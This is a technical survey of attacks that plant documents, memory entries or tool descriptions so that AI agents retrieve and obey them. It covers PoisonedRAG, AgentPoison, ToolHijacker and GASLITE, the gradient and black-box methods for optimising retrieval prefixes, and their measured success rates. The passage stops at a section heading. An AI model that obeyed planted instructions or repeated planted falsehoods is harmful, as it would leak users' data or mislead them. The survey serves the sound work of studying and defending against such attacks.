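# Poisoned content built to be retrieved and then obeyed by AI agents

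## What must happen before a planted text can control an agent?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. An AI agent connects such a model to tools so it can search a mailbox, query a database, run code or send a message to carry out a user's task. The model's training data ends at a certain date and doesn't include the user's private information, so most agents look things up. A search component picks a few texts from a large collection, and the model reads them before it answers or acts. Lewis and Perez (2020) described this arrangement in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and it is still called retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG.

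Strangers write much of the text in these collections, including web pages, incoming email, encyclopaedia articles and tool descriptions from outside developers. Anyone who can add a text to the collection can try to influence the agent without access to the agent or its user. For the attack to work, the search has to pick the planted text, and the model has to do what the attacker wants after reading it.

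### One query, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant how to claim back travel costs. A retriever first picks the few messages from the whole mailbox that the model will read. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate neural network, the embedding model, computes them so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, attacks open-source embedding models that produce lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers.

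The retriever already holds an embedding E(d) for every stored message d. It computes one for the query q and gives each message a score:

score(q, d) = sim(E(q), E(d))

Here sim measures how close the two lists are, most often as the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. The retriever then passes on the k texts with the highest scores, called the top-k. Many of the experiments below use k = 5. The rest of the collection, which may run to millions of texts, never reaches the model. Software combines the five messages with the employee's question and the developer's instructions to form the model's context. The model uses this context to write an answer or call a tool.

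Retrieval is somewhat more complicated in deployed systems. Chang and colleagues observed that agents often rewrite the user's question before they search, sometimes substantially. A second, slower model, called a reranker, may reorder the results before the final selection. An agent may also search many times during one task, and the survey *SoK* (2026) treats each search as another chance to encounter planted content. If a poisoned text had a 5% chance of appearing in each search, and the searches were independent, it would appear at least once in ten searches about 40% of the time.

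### Memories and tools work the same way

An agent's long-term memory is also a searchable collection. In *AgentPoison*, an attack on such memories, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) treat the memory as a set of pairs, each joining a past query to its solution. For a new query, the retriever finds the pairs whose stored queries are closest to it, and the model uses them as worked examples. One of the agents they attacked, a planner for self-driving cars, draws on 23,000 such pairs.

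More recent memory systems process what they store. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five of them in *MemoryDojo*. All five write to memory after a session and search it before the next, but one keeps linked notes, another extracts facts, and a third builds a graph of relations between people and things. A planted text may therefore have to survive a rewrite before a search can find it. In Mem0, one of the five, recognisable content from the poisoned text reached memory only 61% of the time.

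Tool libraries follow the same pattern. Each tool has a tool document that gives its name, what it does and the technical details of how to call it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack called ToolHijacker, describes tool selection as two steps. A retriever compares the user's task with all the tool documents and returns the top k, then the model picks one of those. An attacker who plants a tool document succeeds if the model picks the attacker's tool over the genuine ones.

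### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Poisoned texts (any document, memory entry or tool document that an attacker has planted) can do their damage in two rather different ways.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that a model reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing them. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could place them in "data likely to be retrieved" and so reach other people's applications, and they demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved material all reach the model as text, which makes it hard to tell data from instructions. A model trained to follow instructions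 may therefore follow those in the retrieved material as well.

Knowledge poisoning needs no instruction. The attacker plants a false statement, and the model repeats it or relies on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked question-answering systems in this way. In the mailbox example, a message that directs the assistant to forward the employee's correspondence would be an injection, while a fake notice with the wrong address for expense forms would be knowledge poisoning. The difference matters for defence: an assistant that ignored every planted instruction would still pass on the wrong address. (Poisoned memories can fall somewhere in between. A bad worked example gives no order and need not assert anything false, but the model may imitate it.)

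Both depend on retrieval when a search decides what the model reads, but text can also reach the model without a search. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could affect a browser's chat assistant simply because the user had the page open, and an attacker can also trick a user into pasting hostile text. For someone who has planted one message among thousands, however, the search is a real obstacle, and Chang and colleagues complain that most earlier evaluations avoided it. Some made the poisoned message the latest email and had the user ask for the latest email. Others used a collection that contained a single malicious text.

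### Why one text struggles to do both jobs

Zou and colleagues state the two requirements formally. Their retrieval condition is that the poisoned text must rank in the top k for the target query, so a single planted text must score higher than the k-th best genuine text. Their generation condition is that the text must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer when the model reads it.

A planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Meeting only one of these conditions rarely worked in tests by Zou and colleagues. They planted five copies of each question in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The copies matched the query exactly and filled the top five results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time because the copies didn't contain it. The researchers also tried texts optimised only for their effect on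 the model. These never reached the top five, and the success rate was 2%.

Bare instructions rank just as badly in the search. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction to give a fixed reply, with nothing added to help it rank, in 11 standard collections that ranged from scientific abstracts to web passages. They ran 100 queries against each collection, and the instruction never appeared in the top five results. The search ranks text higher when it shares a subject with the query, as an email about expenses does with a question about expenses. Almost nothing people ask shares a subject with an order to disregard other material and reply in a certain way.

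The conflict is milder for knowledge poisoning, because a false statement about a topic is still about the topic. When Zou and colleagues planted false passages without optimising them for ranking, the passages filled 48% of the top-five places on the Wikipedia collection, and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions. On a second benchmark, HotpotQA, the passages filled 99% of the places and the attack succeeded for every question. The finding that unoptimised texts are never retrieved therefore applies only to instructions, not to false statements.

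Even a page that already ranks well can lose its place when someone adds an instruction to it. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied product pages altered to make a shopping assistant recommend them. They appended a fixed instruction to pages ranked tenth. With the search results frozen, the reranker moved these pages up to about fourth on average. When the researchers reran the search on the altered pages, only 59% were still in the top ten. They attribute the drop to the added text diluting the content that had made the page relevant.

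Zou and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues all get round the conflict by building the poisoned text from two parts. The retrieval part is meant to make the whole text rank highly, and the payload part is meant to change what the model says or does. The difficulty is then to join them without making either less effective.

### How the success rates multiply

Since an attack can fail at either step, it takes more than one number to describe it. The retrieval rate is how often the poisoned text reaches the top-k. The conditional success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants once the text is in its context. The end-to-end success rate counts successes over all queries, whether or not the search found the text. If the text can have no effect unless the retriever picks it, then:

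end-to-end success rate = retrieval rate × conditional success rate

Take 100 queries, a retrieval rate of 0.9 and a conditional success rate of 0.6. The text reaches the model 90 times and works in 54 of those cases, so the end-to-end rate is 0.54. Now keep the payload and let the retrieval rate fall to 0.01. The end-to-end rate drops to 0.006. At zero the most persuasive payload imaginable is harmless. (Near zero, a lot depends on traffic: at a million queries a day, a retrieval rate of one in ten thousand would still mean 60 successes.)

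Yang and colleagues planted a single instruction in the output of one tool and recorded what an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna did in later tasks. A memory system called A-MEM returned poisoned content in 89.8% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. Another system, Graphiti, returned poisoned content in only 33.4% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 23.2% of those, or 7.8% of all later tasks. The model was about equally easy to influence in both cases, so nearly all of the difference in the attack's overall success came from how often each system returned the poisoned content.

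An agent may also retrieve a planted page without obeying it. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of a filter for search results, selected 104 cases in which a planted page had already reached the top five and gave the results to two small models. It confirmed no hijacks, though four cases in each test condition stayed unresolved. This is weak evidence that the models were safe, because the task asked for a verdict on a scientific claim, each source was at most 450 characters long, and the researchers settled their test for a hijack only after looking at preliminary results. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high retrieval rate as a measure of harm.

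Published figures do not always fit the formula, because researchers define the steps differently. Chen and colleagues report averages of 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the target action and 62.6% for the final effect on the agent's surroundings. The first two multiply to about 48%, well below the third. Their retrieval figure counts only cases where every retrieved example was poisoned, but a mixture of genuine and poisoned examples can presumably still mislead the agent.

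### What a threat model has to fix

An attack's success rate means little without its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. The attacker first needs write access to a source the agent reads. Anyone can send an email or put up a web page, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker can publish a tool on an open platform. An agent's private memory is harder to reach. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can insert entries directly, for instance because a third party hosts the memory. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the attacker controls one tool result and has to rely on the agent's own software to save it.

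The number of planted texts also matters. If the retriever returns five texts (k = 5), five poisoned texts can fill all the results, but a single one shares the context with four genuine texts that may contradict it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies this number separately from how much the attacker knows about the query and how widely the contamination spreads.

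The attacker's knowledge of the system also matters. A white-box attacker knows a component's parameters, a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and observe its outputs, and a no-box attacker can do neither. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Zou and colleagues, for example, say "black-box" for a retriever that the attacker cannot query, which this report calls no-box. A no-box attacker can still practise on a shadow system, an imitation of the target with its own retriever, model and data, and hope that the attack also works on the target. The attacker's access can differ between components, as it does in several of the main attacks.

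| Attack | Planted texts | Access to retriever | Access to model | User's query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | Five per question | White-box or no-box | No-box | The exact question that the attacker chose |
| AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues) | 2 to 20 in the main tests | White-box | White-box or black-box | Any query that contains the trigger |
| ToolHijacker (Shi and colleagues) | One tool document | No-box | No-box | Any wording of a chosen task |
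| Chang and colleagues | One per query | Black-box | No-box | A natural query that the attacker has anticipated |

The last column hides the largest differences. A trigger is a word or phrase in the user's query that calls up the poisoned text. Queries without it return ordinary results, so the attack can stay dormant, but someone has to get the trigger into a query. An attack on natural queries needs no trigger, but the attacker has to guess what people will ask. Shi and colleagues therefore optimise over many invented wordings of one task and test on wordings the attacker has not seen. Chang and colleagues need no trigger either, but in their basic setting they tailor each poisoned text to a query they already have.

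## How can a planted text be made to rank above genuine ones?

An attacker who plants an instruction usually starts with the payload part, because it carries the aim, and then looks for a retrieval part that will get the whole text into the top-k. Chang and colleagues write this search as an optimisation problem. Let q be the query, a the payload part and x the retrieval part that goes in front of it. The attacker wants the x that makes this score as high as possible:

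f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ∥ a))

The sign ∥ joins the two parts into one text. The retriever computes a single embedding for the whole text, so the payload always affects the score, and an off-topic one lowers it.

A planted text must score higher than the k-th best genuine text, but an attacker who cannot read the collection doesn't know what that score is. Chang and colleagues say that finding a retrieval part that beats it is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They therefore aim for the highest f they can get with a fixed number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model splits text into. More tokens give the attacker more combinations to choose from but make the addition longer and easier to notice.

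### Copying the query

The simplest way to get a planted text retrieved is to copy the query into it. This requires no access to the embedding model and raises the text's retrieval score, but often not by enough to outrank genuine texts.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and a text's embedding is the average of its tokens' vectors. (This is a simplification, because real models first pass the tokens through a network in which they affect one another.) The query lies at (1, 0). The payload part has thirty tokens that average (0.1, 0.9), which gives it a cosine of 0.11 with the query. If the attacker adds ten tokens at (1, 0), for example by copying the query, the cosine of the whole text rises to 0.43. If the fifth-best genuine text scores 0.75, the attack still fails. The attacker would need 28 copied tokens to pass that score, almost as many as the payload part contains.

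Now suppose the attacker adds ten tokens at (1, −2) instead. Their first number is the same as the copied tokens', and their second offsets most of the payload's. The average of all forty tokens becomes (0.325, 0.175), and the cosine is 0.88, well above the rival's. So the best retrieval part is the one that brings the whole planted text, payload included, closest to the query, even if other text would be more similar to the query on its own. It may look nothing like a question.

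Experiments show that copying the query into a planted text often fails to make it rank highly. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, planted passages in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. Each passage opened with a fixed toxic statement. The statement alone never reached the top ten on any of the nine embedding models tested. When the researchers filled the rest of the passage with the query, the passage reached the top ten for between 31% and 59% of queries on seven of the models, 90% on Arctic and 96% on Contriever. Many earlier papers on poisoning used Contriever, so copying may have looked more effective than it generally is.

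Copying also works badly when the query is long. On ArguAna, where queries average 193 words, Chang and colleagues got the copied query into the top five only about 20% of the time. Their prefixes had at most 20 tokens, so they presumably held only a fragment of each query.

A payload that is already on topic needs less added text to rank highly. Chang and colleagues planted one false statement per question in Natural Questions, a collection of Wikipedia passages. When they added a copy of the query to each statement, the system gave the attacker's answer 58% of the time. Adding just two well-chosen tokens instead worked equally well.

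### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

A white-box attacker can calculate which tokens to use. Most white-box attacks on retrieval build on HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers. HotFlip starts with arbitrary tokens and replaces them step by step. An embedding model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so running the model on every replacement at every position would take far too long.

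The gradient provides a shortcut. Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, and the gradient is a list of slopes that gives how fast the score would change if each number in that vector moved slightly. If a swap at position i replaces the vector e_old with e_new, HotFlip estimates the new score as:

f(after the swap) ≈ f(now) + (e_new − e_old) · g_i

Here g_i is the gradient at position i, and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, because it assumes the score changes linearly near the current text. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The algorithm then runs the model on only the most promising candidates, keeps the swap with the best actual score, and repeats from the new text.

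In the invented example, the text with the copied query scores 0.434. Replacing one token at (1, 0) with one at (1, −2) raises the score to 0.461, close to the formula's prediction of 0.460. Replacing all ten at once raises it to 0.88, but the formula predicts only 0.69. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so HotFlip checks its candidates and recalculates the gradient as it goes.

The attacker optimises a sequence of tokens but has to plant it as text. The target's retriever splits that text into tokens again, and if the new tokens differ, it embeds a sequence that the attacker never optimised. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a HotFlip attack that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 and found that it did worse than copying the query on three of the nine models, mainly because the tokens had changed in this way.

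Their own attack, GASLITE, discards token sequences that change when decoded to text and tokenized again. It also averages the gradient over several slight variations of the text and makes several token swaps per gradient calculation. When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE ranked the planted passage first for every query on all nine models. This is a worst case, because the attacker also had the model's parameters. But the result means that a low success rate for HotFlip is weak evidence that a model would resist a better search.

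### Searching without the model's parameters

Companies that sell embeddings usually keep their model's parameters secret, but a customer can still send in a text and get its embedding back. This is the access that Chang and colleagues assume. They use the cross-entropy method, a technique that statisticians first developed for simulating rare events. For each position in the retrieval part, the algorithm keeps a table with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the start all tokens are equally likely. It then repeats four steps:

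1. Sample many candidate retrieval parts, drawing the token at each position from that position's table.
2. Join each candidate to the payload part, request the embedding and calculate f.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores.
4. Update each table so that tokens common among the kept candidates become more likely.

The update for a token v at one position is:

new p(v) = (1 − α) × old p(v) + α × (share of kept candidates with v at that position)

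The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the tables change. If α is 0.2 and a token with a probability of 0.1% appears in 5% of the kept candidates, its new probability is about 1.1%, so the algorithm will try it roughly eleven times as often in the next round. After enough rounds, most samples consist of tokens from high-scoring candidates, and the algorithm returns the best candidate it has seen. Because it treats the positions as independent, it needs only ten tables for ten positions, whereas a single table of all ten-token sequences would be too large to store.

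For the search, Chang and colleagues spent $0.21 per query on embeddings from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and no more than $0.76 with any service they tried. With open-source models on a single high-end graphics processor, the search took between 1.6 and 7.6 minutes.

They also prove a theorem about it. Suppose the score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each position:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

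Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the search finds a retrieval part whose score is within ε of the best possible. The number of rounds grows with log |V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and the number of samples per round grows with log(1/δ), so the total number of calls to the embedding model grows with log |V| × log(1/δ). A greedy search that tried every token at each of n positions would need n × |V| calls.

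The assumption is strong because it requires each token to add the same amount to the score whatever the other tokens are. Cosine similarity doesn't behave like that even in the two-number example, where replacing the first copied token with one at (1, −2) adds 0.028 to the score and replacing the tenth the same way adds 0.058, because the earlier replacements have already offset much of the payload. Chang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that many embedding models pool their tokens into one vector and so are less sensitive to word order. That makes a sum a plausible rough model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success on any real embedding model, so the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

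### What the search achieved

Chang and colleagues ran their main tests on the same 11 collections from the search benchmark BEIR in which the bare fixed-reply instruction had never reached the top five. They kept that instruction as the payload, added a retrieval part and planted one text per query. They used gte-modernbert-base, a fairly small open-source embedding model.

A retrieval part of 5 to 10 tokens was enough for a near-perfect retrieval rate on seven of the collections: NFCorpus, Natural Questions, SciFact, HotpotQA, DBPedia, SciDocs and FEVER. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but about 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80% and sometimes to 90%. Since the payload stayed the same, the whole gain came from the retrieval part. These tests used only embedding-based search, without the rerankers or keyword matching that many deployed systems add.

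The retrieval part can also be reused to some extent. When the researchers put one optimised for a particular payload in front of other payloads, it raised the similarity to the query in every case, in the best cases from around −0.1 to 0.76. That would be enough to rank in some collections but not in others, so reuse could save an attacker effort but would not guarantee the result. In a further test that used images as queries to search a text collection, a few optimised tokens again gave near-perfect retrieval.

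### Competition from genuine texts

Whether an attack failed depended more on how well the genuine documents already matched the query than on the size of the collection. Chang and colleagues call this corpus competition and measure it as the similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document, the score a planted text has to beat. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was about as easy to attack as the far smaller NFCorpus.

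On NFCorpus, the competing texts' similarity to the query averaged around 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The similarity needed to reach the top five varies enough between queries to decide the outcome, and the planted text's similarity is often close to that threshold.

This suggests that an obscure question is more exposed than a common one. If an employee asks about travel expenses and the mailbox holds twenty good answers, a planted message has to match the question more closely than nearly all of them to reach the top five. If the mailbox holds only one vague mention, the other four places go to messages that barely match, which are easier to outrank. However, the comparison uses averages, and most collections had too few failures to say much about them.

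### When the attacker optimises on the wrong model

An attacker may not know which embedding model the target uses. Chang and colleagues therefore optimised retrieval parts on each of eight models and tested them on all eight, using FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. They also scattered the tokens of each retrieval part at random through the planted text. The table gives the top-five retrieval rates.

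| Target's embedding model | Optimised on the same model | Optimised on one of the other seven | Same model, tokens scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-modernbert-base | 100% | 40–60% | 90% |
| Contriever | 100% | 20–40% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 100% | 90–100% | 68% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100% | 70–90% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 100% | 70–100% | 80% |
| Qwen text-embedding-v4 | 100% | 60–100% | 86% |
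| Voyage voyage-3.5-lite | 100% | 30–60% | 88% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 90% | 0–30% | 6% |

When the attacker had direct access to the target's model, the attack worked about equally well on small and large models, both open and commercial. Every figure in the first two columns is a multiple of ten, which is consistent with a sample of only ten queries, so a ten-point gap may reflect a difference of one query.

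When attackers had no access to the target model and optimised on another, their success depended heavily on which model they targeted. The four Qwen models were easy targets for nearly all retrieval parts, so the good transfer that Chang and colleagues observe within the Qwen family may not be due to the models' similarity. Retrieval parts optimised on gte-modernbert-base, which isn't a Qwen model, still worked 70% to 90% of the time on all four. Retrieval parts optimised on other models seldom worked on OpenAI's model, but those optimised on OpenAI's model worked at least 60% of the time on six of the other seven models, all but Contriever, and at least 80% of the time on the four Qwen models.

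If each token contributed a fixed amount wherever it stood, as the theorem assumes, scattering the tokens would not weaken the attack. On five of the eight models, the attack lost 20 points or less. It collapsed on OpenAI's model, which Chang and colleagues attribute to stronger encoding of position. It also fell to 22% on Contriever, even though Contriever averages its token vectors much as the invented example does. Contriever averages the vectors only after the network has mixed the tokens, so averaging alone doesn't make order irrelevant. Sensitivity to order also doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can query it. The researchers still reached 60% on OpenAI's model when they optimised tokens for the end of the text.

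### One known query or many unknown ones

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knows the query. But users phrase the same question in many ways, and an attacker may want to reach all of those users. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip to write passages that would rank highly for a wide range of queries they had not seen.

The usual approach is to collect sample queries and maximise the planted text's average similarity to them. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that this is equivalent to maximising its similarity to a single point, the average of the sample queries' embeddings. The approach works better when the queries are close together. If two queries point in directions 40 degrees apart, a text halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with each. If they are 90 degrees apart, a text halfway between them scores only 0.71 with each and would rank below a competing text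 that scores 0.75. An attacker who can plant several texts can therefore group similar sample queries and aim one text at each group.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on MS MARCO at three levels of attacker knowledge. At the second and third levels, they measured success only on queries that the attack had not used.

| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for every query on all nine models |
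| The subject, with sample queries about it | 10 | In the top ten for more than half the queries, on average, on six of nine models |
| Only a broad sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | In the top ten for 5–20% of queries on most models |

The middle case is probably the most realistic, because someone who wants to spread a claim about a public figure can guess that people will ask about that figure, but not how they will word their questions. Ten passages make up about one in a million of the passages in the collection. With the broad sample, by contrast, a single passage had no effect.

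To see whether a better search for the planted passage's wording would help, the researchers calculated how well a passage would do if it had exactly the embedding they were aiming for. GASLITE already achieved most of that ideal attack's success on every model. The remaining limit seems to come mostly from how the queries are spread out, at least for attacks that aim at an average of the queries.

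*SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that a document optimised for two related queries reached the top ten 76.3% of the time, while one optimised for five queries did so 58.4% of the time.

An attack on a whole subject can succeed despite genuine competition. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added 200 passages promoting its real competitors to MS MARCO. Ten ordinary advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top ten results for questions about buying a phone. After optimisation, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of questions that the attack had not used.

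They also reused passages about Harry Potter, unchanged, against OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches a user's documents. They hid ten of these passages in the text of the novels, which the application then split into its own chunks. At least one planted passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% for the same message without a retrieval part. The answers turned hostile to the character for 35% of the questions, a little over half of those where the search had found a planted passage.

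Those attacks needed the model's parameters, but a later one needs only the embeddings that a service returns. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) adapted a random search that other researchers had developed to make chatbots break their rules. In a collection of 8 million passages, ten passages optimised this way against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reached the top ten for most new queries about Harry Potter. The demonstration was small and covered only one subject, but it shows that an attacker without the parameters can still target queries that aren't known in advance.

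### Why some embedding models are easier to attack

Newer embedding models are often built from large language models, and some of them have resisted broad attacks much better. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used HotFlip against eight models and counted an attack as successful if any planted text reached the top 20 for a new query. With 50 planted texts in MS MARCO, the success rate was 89% on Contriever, 6% on BGE-M3 and at most about 10% on the six models built from large language models. One of these, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, stayed at 0% in every test. (This is not the GTE model used in Chang and colleagues' main experiments.) But on HotpotQA, the rate for Linq, another of the six, rose to 44%.

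Li and colleagues also tested the planted texts written for each model on every other model, and the success rate was always below 1%. Chang and colleagues reported much higher transfer rates, which is consistent with this result because they optimised each text for one known query. Li and colleagues' texts had to be retrieved for new queries on many subjects, which was difficult even on most of the models they were written for.

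These low rates partly reflect the choice of attack. HotFlip is a comparatively weak search method, whereas GASLITE put its passage in the top ten for every known query on two newer models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and GTE-ModernBERT. When the attacker knew only the subject of the queries, both models were about as vulnerable as the average older model. Li and colleagues tested a larger Qwen3 model, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a score near zero against HotFlip is weak evidence that a model is safe.

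Contriever's weakness comes more specifically from ranking texts by the dot product, which grows with the length of the two vectors as well as with how closely their directions agree. An attacker can therefore raise a planted text's rank by making its vector very long, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE did this. This method doesn't work against cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Many earlier experiments used Contriever, so their success rates may overstate the danger to systems that rank by cosine.

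Some models that use cosine similarity crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts look fairly similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that these models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because one planted text can lie close to many queries. On MS MARCO, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between this crowding and the success of poisoning, though across only seven models. When they trained a model to spread its embeddings more evenly, it did not become consistently more robust. Crowding may help identify vulnerable models, but there is no good evidence yet that reducing it would make them harder to attack.

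## How does PoisonedRAG make one document both retrieved and believed?

To succeed, a planted text must reach the top-k and then change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG in 2024 to do both, and later attacks such as CorruptRAG and PIDP-Attack build on its two-part design. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker wants the system to give a particular false answer to a particular question. Here, a model "believes" a planted text if it gives the text's claim as its answer.

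### From one objective to two conditions

The attacker picks M questions and a false answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ. The attacker then looks for a set Γ of planted texts, N for each question, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the genuine collection, and D ∪ Γ is that collection plus the attacker's planted texts. The retriever returns the top k texts for Qᵢ from this larger collection, and LLM(…) is the model's answer given those texts. The bracket equals 1 if that answer is the one the attacker wants and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the end-to-end success rate over the chosen questions.

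The attacker can't maximise this directly with gradients. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that picking the top texts and picking each output word are both discrete choices, so a small change in a planted text often has no effect until it abruptly switches one of those choices. The attacker would also need the model's parameters and the whole genuine collection.

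Zou and colleagues therefore work with the retrieval condition and the generation condition instead. They simplify the generation condition by testing whether each planted text, as the model's entire context, produces the false answer. They reason that a text that passes is also more likely to work alongside others. But it may still fail next to a text that contradicts it, which the test doesn't check.

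### Writing the payload part first

PoisonedRAG starts with the payload, which Zou and colleagues call I. The attacker asks a language model to write a short passage that supports the false answer, then checks whether a model given the passage and the question replies with that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for another passage. In the main tests, GPT-4 needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts per passage on average, depending on the collection.

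Zou and colleagues considered optimising the passage with gradients but decided against it, because the attacker may not have the target model's parameters, the calculation takes a lot of compute for a large model, and the resulting text may not work on other models. A passage in ordinary prose avoids these problems.

The retrieval part, S, goes in front of the finished passage. An attacker who can't even query the retriever simply copies the question. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters starts from the question and uses HotFlip to look for something better:

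S = the S′ that maximises sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ∥ I))

The formula has both f_Q and f_T because some retrievers use one network for questions and another for documents. Otherwise, this is the same search for a high-ranking prefix that Chang and colleagues later ran, but the payload is a false passage instead of an instruction. The formula doesn't measure whether the model still bases its answer on the false passage once the prefix is added.

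A copied question carries little risk of this kind, because a question followed by an answer is ordinary text, like an FAQ entry.

### How well it worked

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections: Natural Questions with 2.68 million texts, HotpotQA with 5.23 million and MS MARCO with 8.84 million. For each collection, they chose 100 closed questions (ones with a short factual answer) and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned the five top-ranked texts. The default system used the Contriever retriever and Google's PaLM 2 model. Without an attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively.

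When the retrieval part was a copy of the question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the Natural Questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS MARCO questions. The rates for seven other models, including GPT-4, were between 88% and 98%. Two other retrievers gave similar results on PaLM 2, as did ranking by cosine similarity, so the weakness of Contriever's dot product doesn't explain the attack's success. On a full copy of the English Wikipedia with 21 million passages, the attack succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions.

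Knowing the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker. HotFlip prefixes, which use those parameters, filled slightly more of the top-five places than copied questions did, but the success rates on PaLM 2 were no higher, at 97%, 94% and 90%. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's odd tokens slightly disturb the passage's meaning, and that a copied question may help get the model to give the attacker's answer as well as get the passage retrieved.

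These success rates count any reply that contains the attacker's answer, which is sometimes too generous. One planted passage made a false claim about who composed a piece of music, but set the claim in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated it and added that someone else had actually written the music, yet the reply still counted as a success. When the researchers checked replies by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The largest drop for any model was eight percentage points.

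The attack had little effect on other questions. Planted texts containing copies of the targeted questions were retrieved for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, and they changed none of the answers. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

Zou and colleagues also attacked a simple agent that reasons in steps, writes its own search requests and can search repeatedly. Success rates fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. One likely reason is that a copied question matches the user's wording better than it matches the agent's search requests, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

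### Testing each condition separately

The comparison attacks show how much each part contributes. Each table cell gives the share of the top five places that the planted texts filled, followed by the success rate on PaLM 2.

| What the attacker planted (five texts per question) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
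| An instruction that contains the question | 73%, 62% | 99%, 93% | 75%, 71% |
| The question and the false passage | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |
| A HotFlip prefix and the false passage | 100%, 97% | 100%, 94% | 94%, 90% |

The generation condition matters on all three collections, since the question alone almost never worked, but how much a separate retrieval part helps varies. Adding the question raised the success rate by 28 points on Natural Questions, where it also doubled the poisoned passages' share of the retrieved results, and by 34 points on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA there was nothing to gain. Its questions tend to name specific people or works, and a passage written to answer one probably repeats those names, which would make it rank highly even without the question added.

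Optimising for rank can also weaken a passage. When Zou and colleagues removed the retrieval part from their white-box texts, the remainder filled 93% of the places on Natural Questions, far more than the untouched passages did. But it succeeded only 51% of the time, less often than the untouched passages. Presumably HotFlip had altered the passages themselves, making them easier to find but less convincing.

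Some attacks failed simply because the planted passage included the correct answer. In one example, the passage mentioned the real name of a chemical ion while claiming that everyone now used a different one, and GPT-3.5 answered with the real name. Other attacks failed because a genuine text had also reached the top five and the model used it instead.

### Five planted texts for five places

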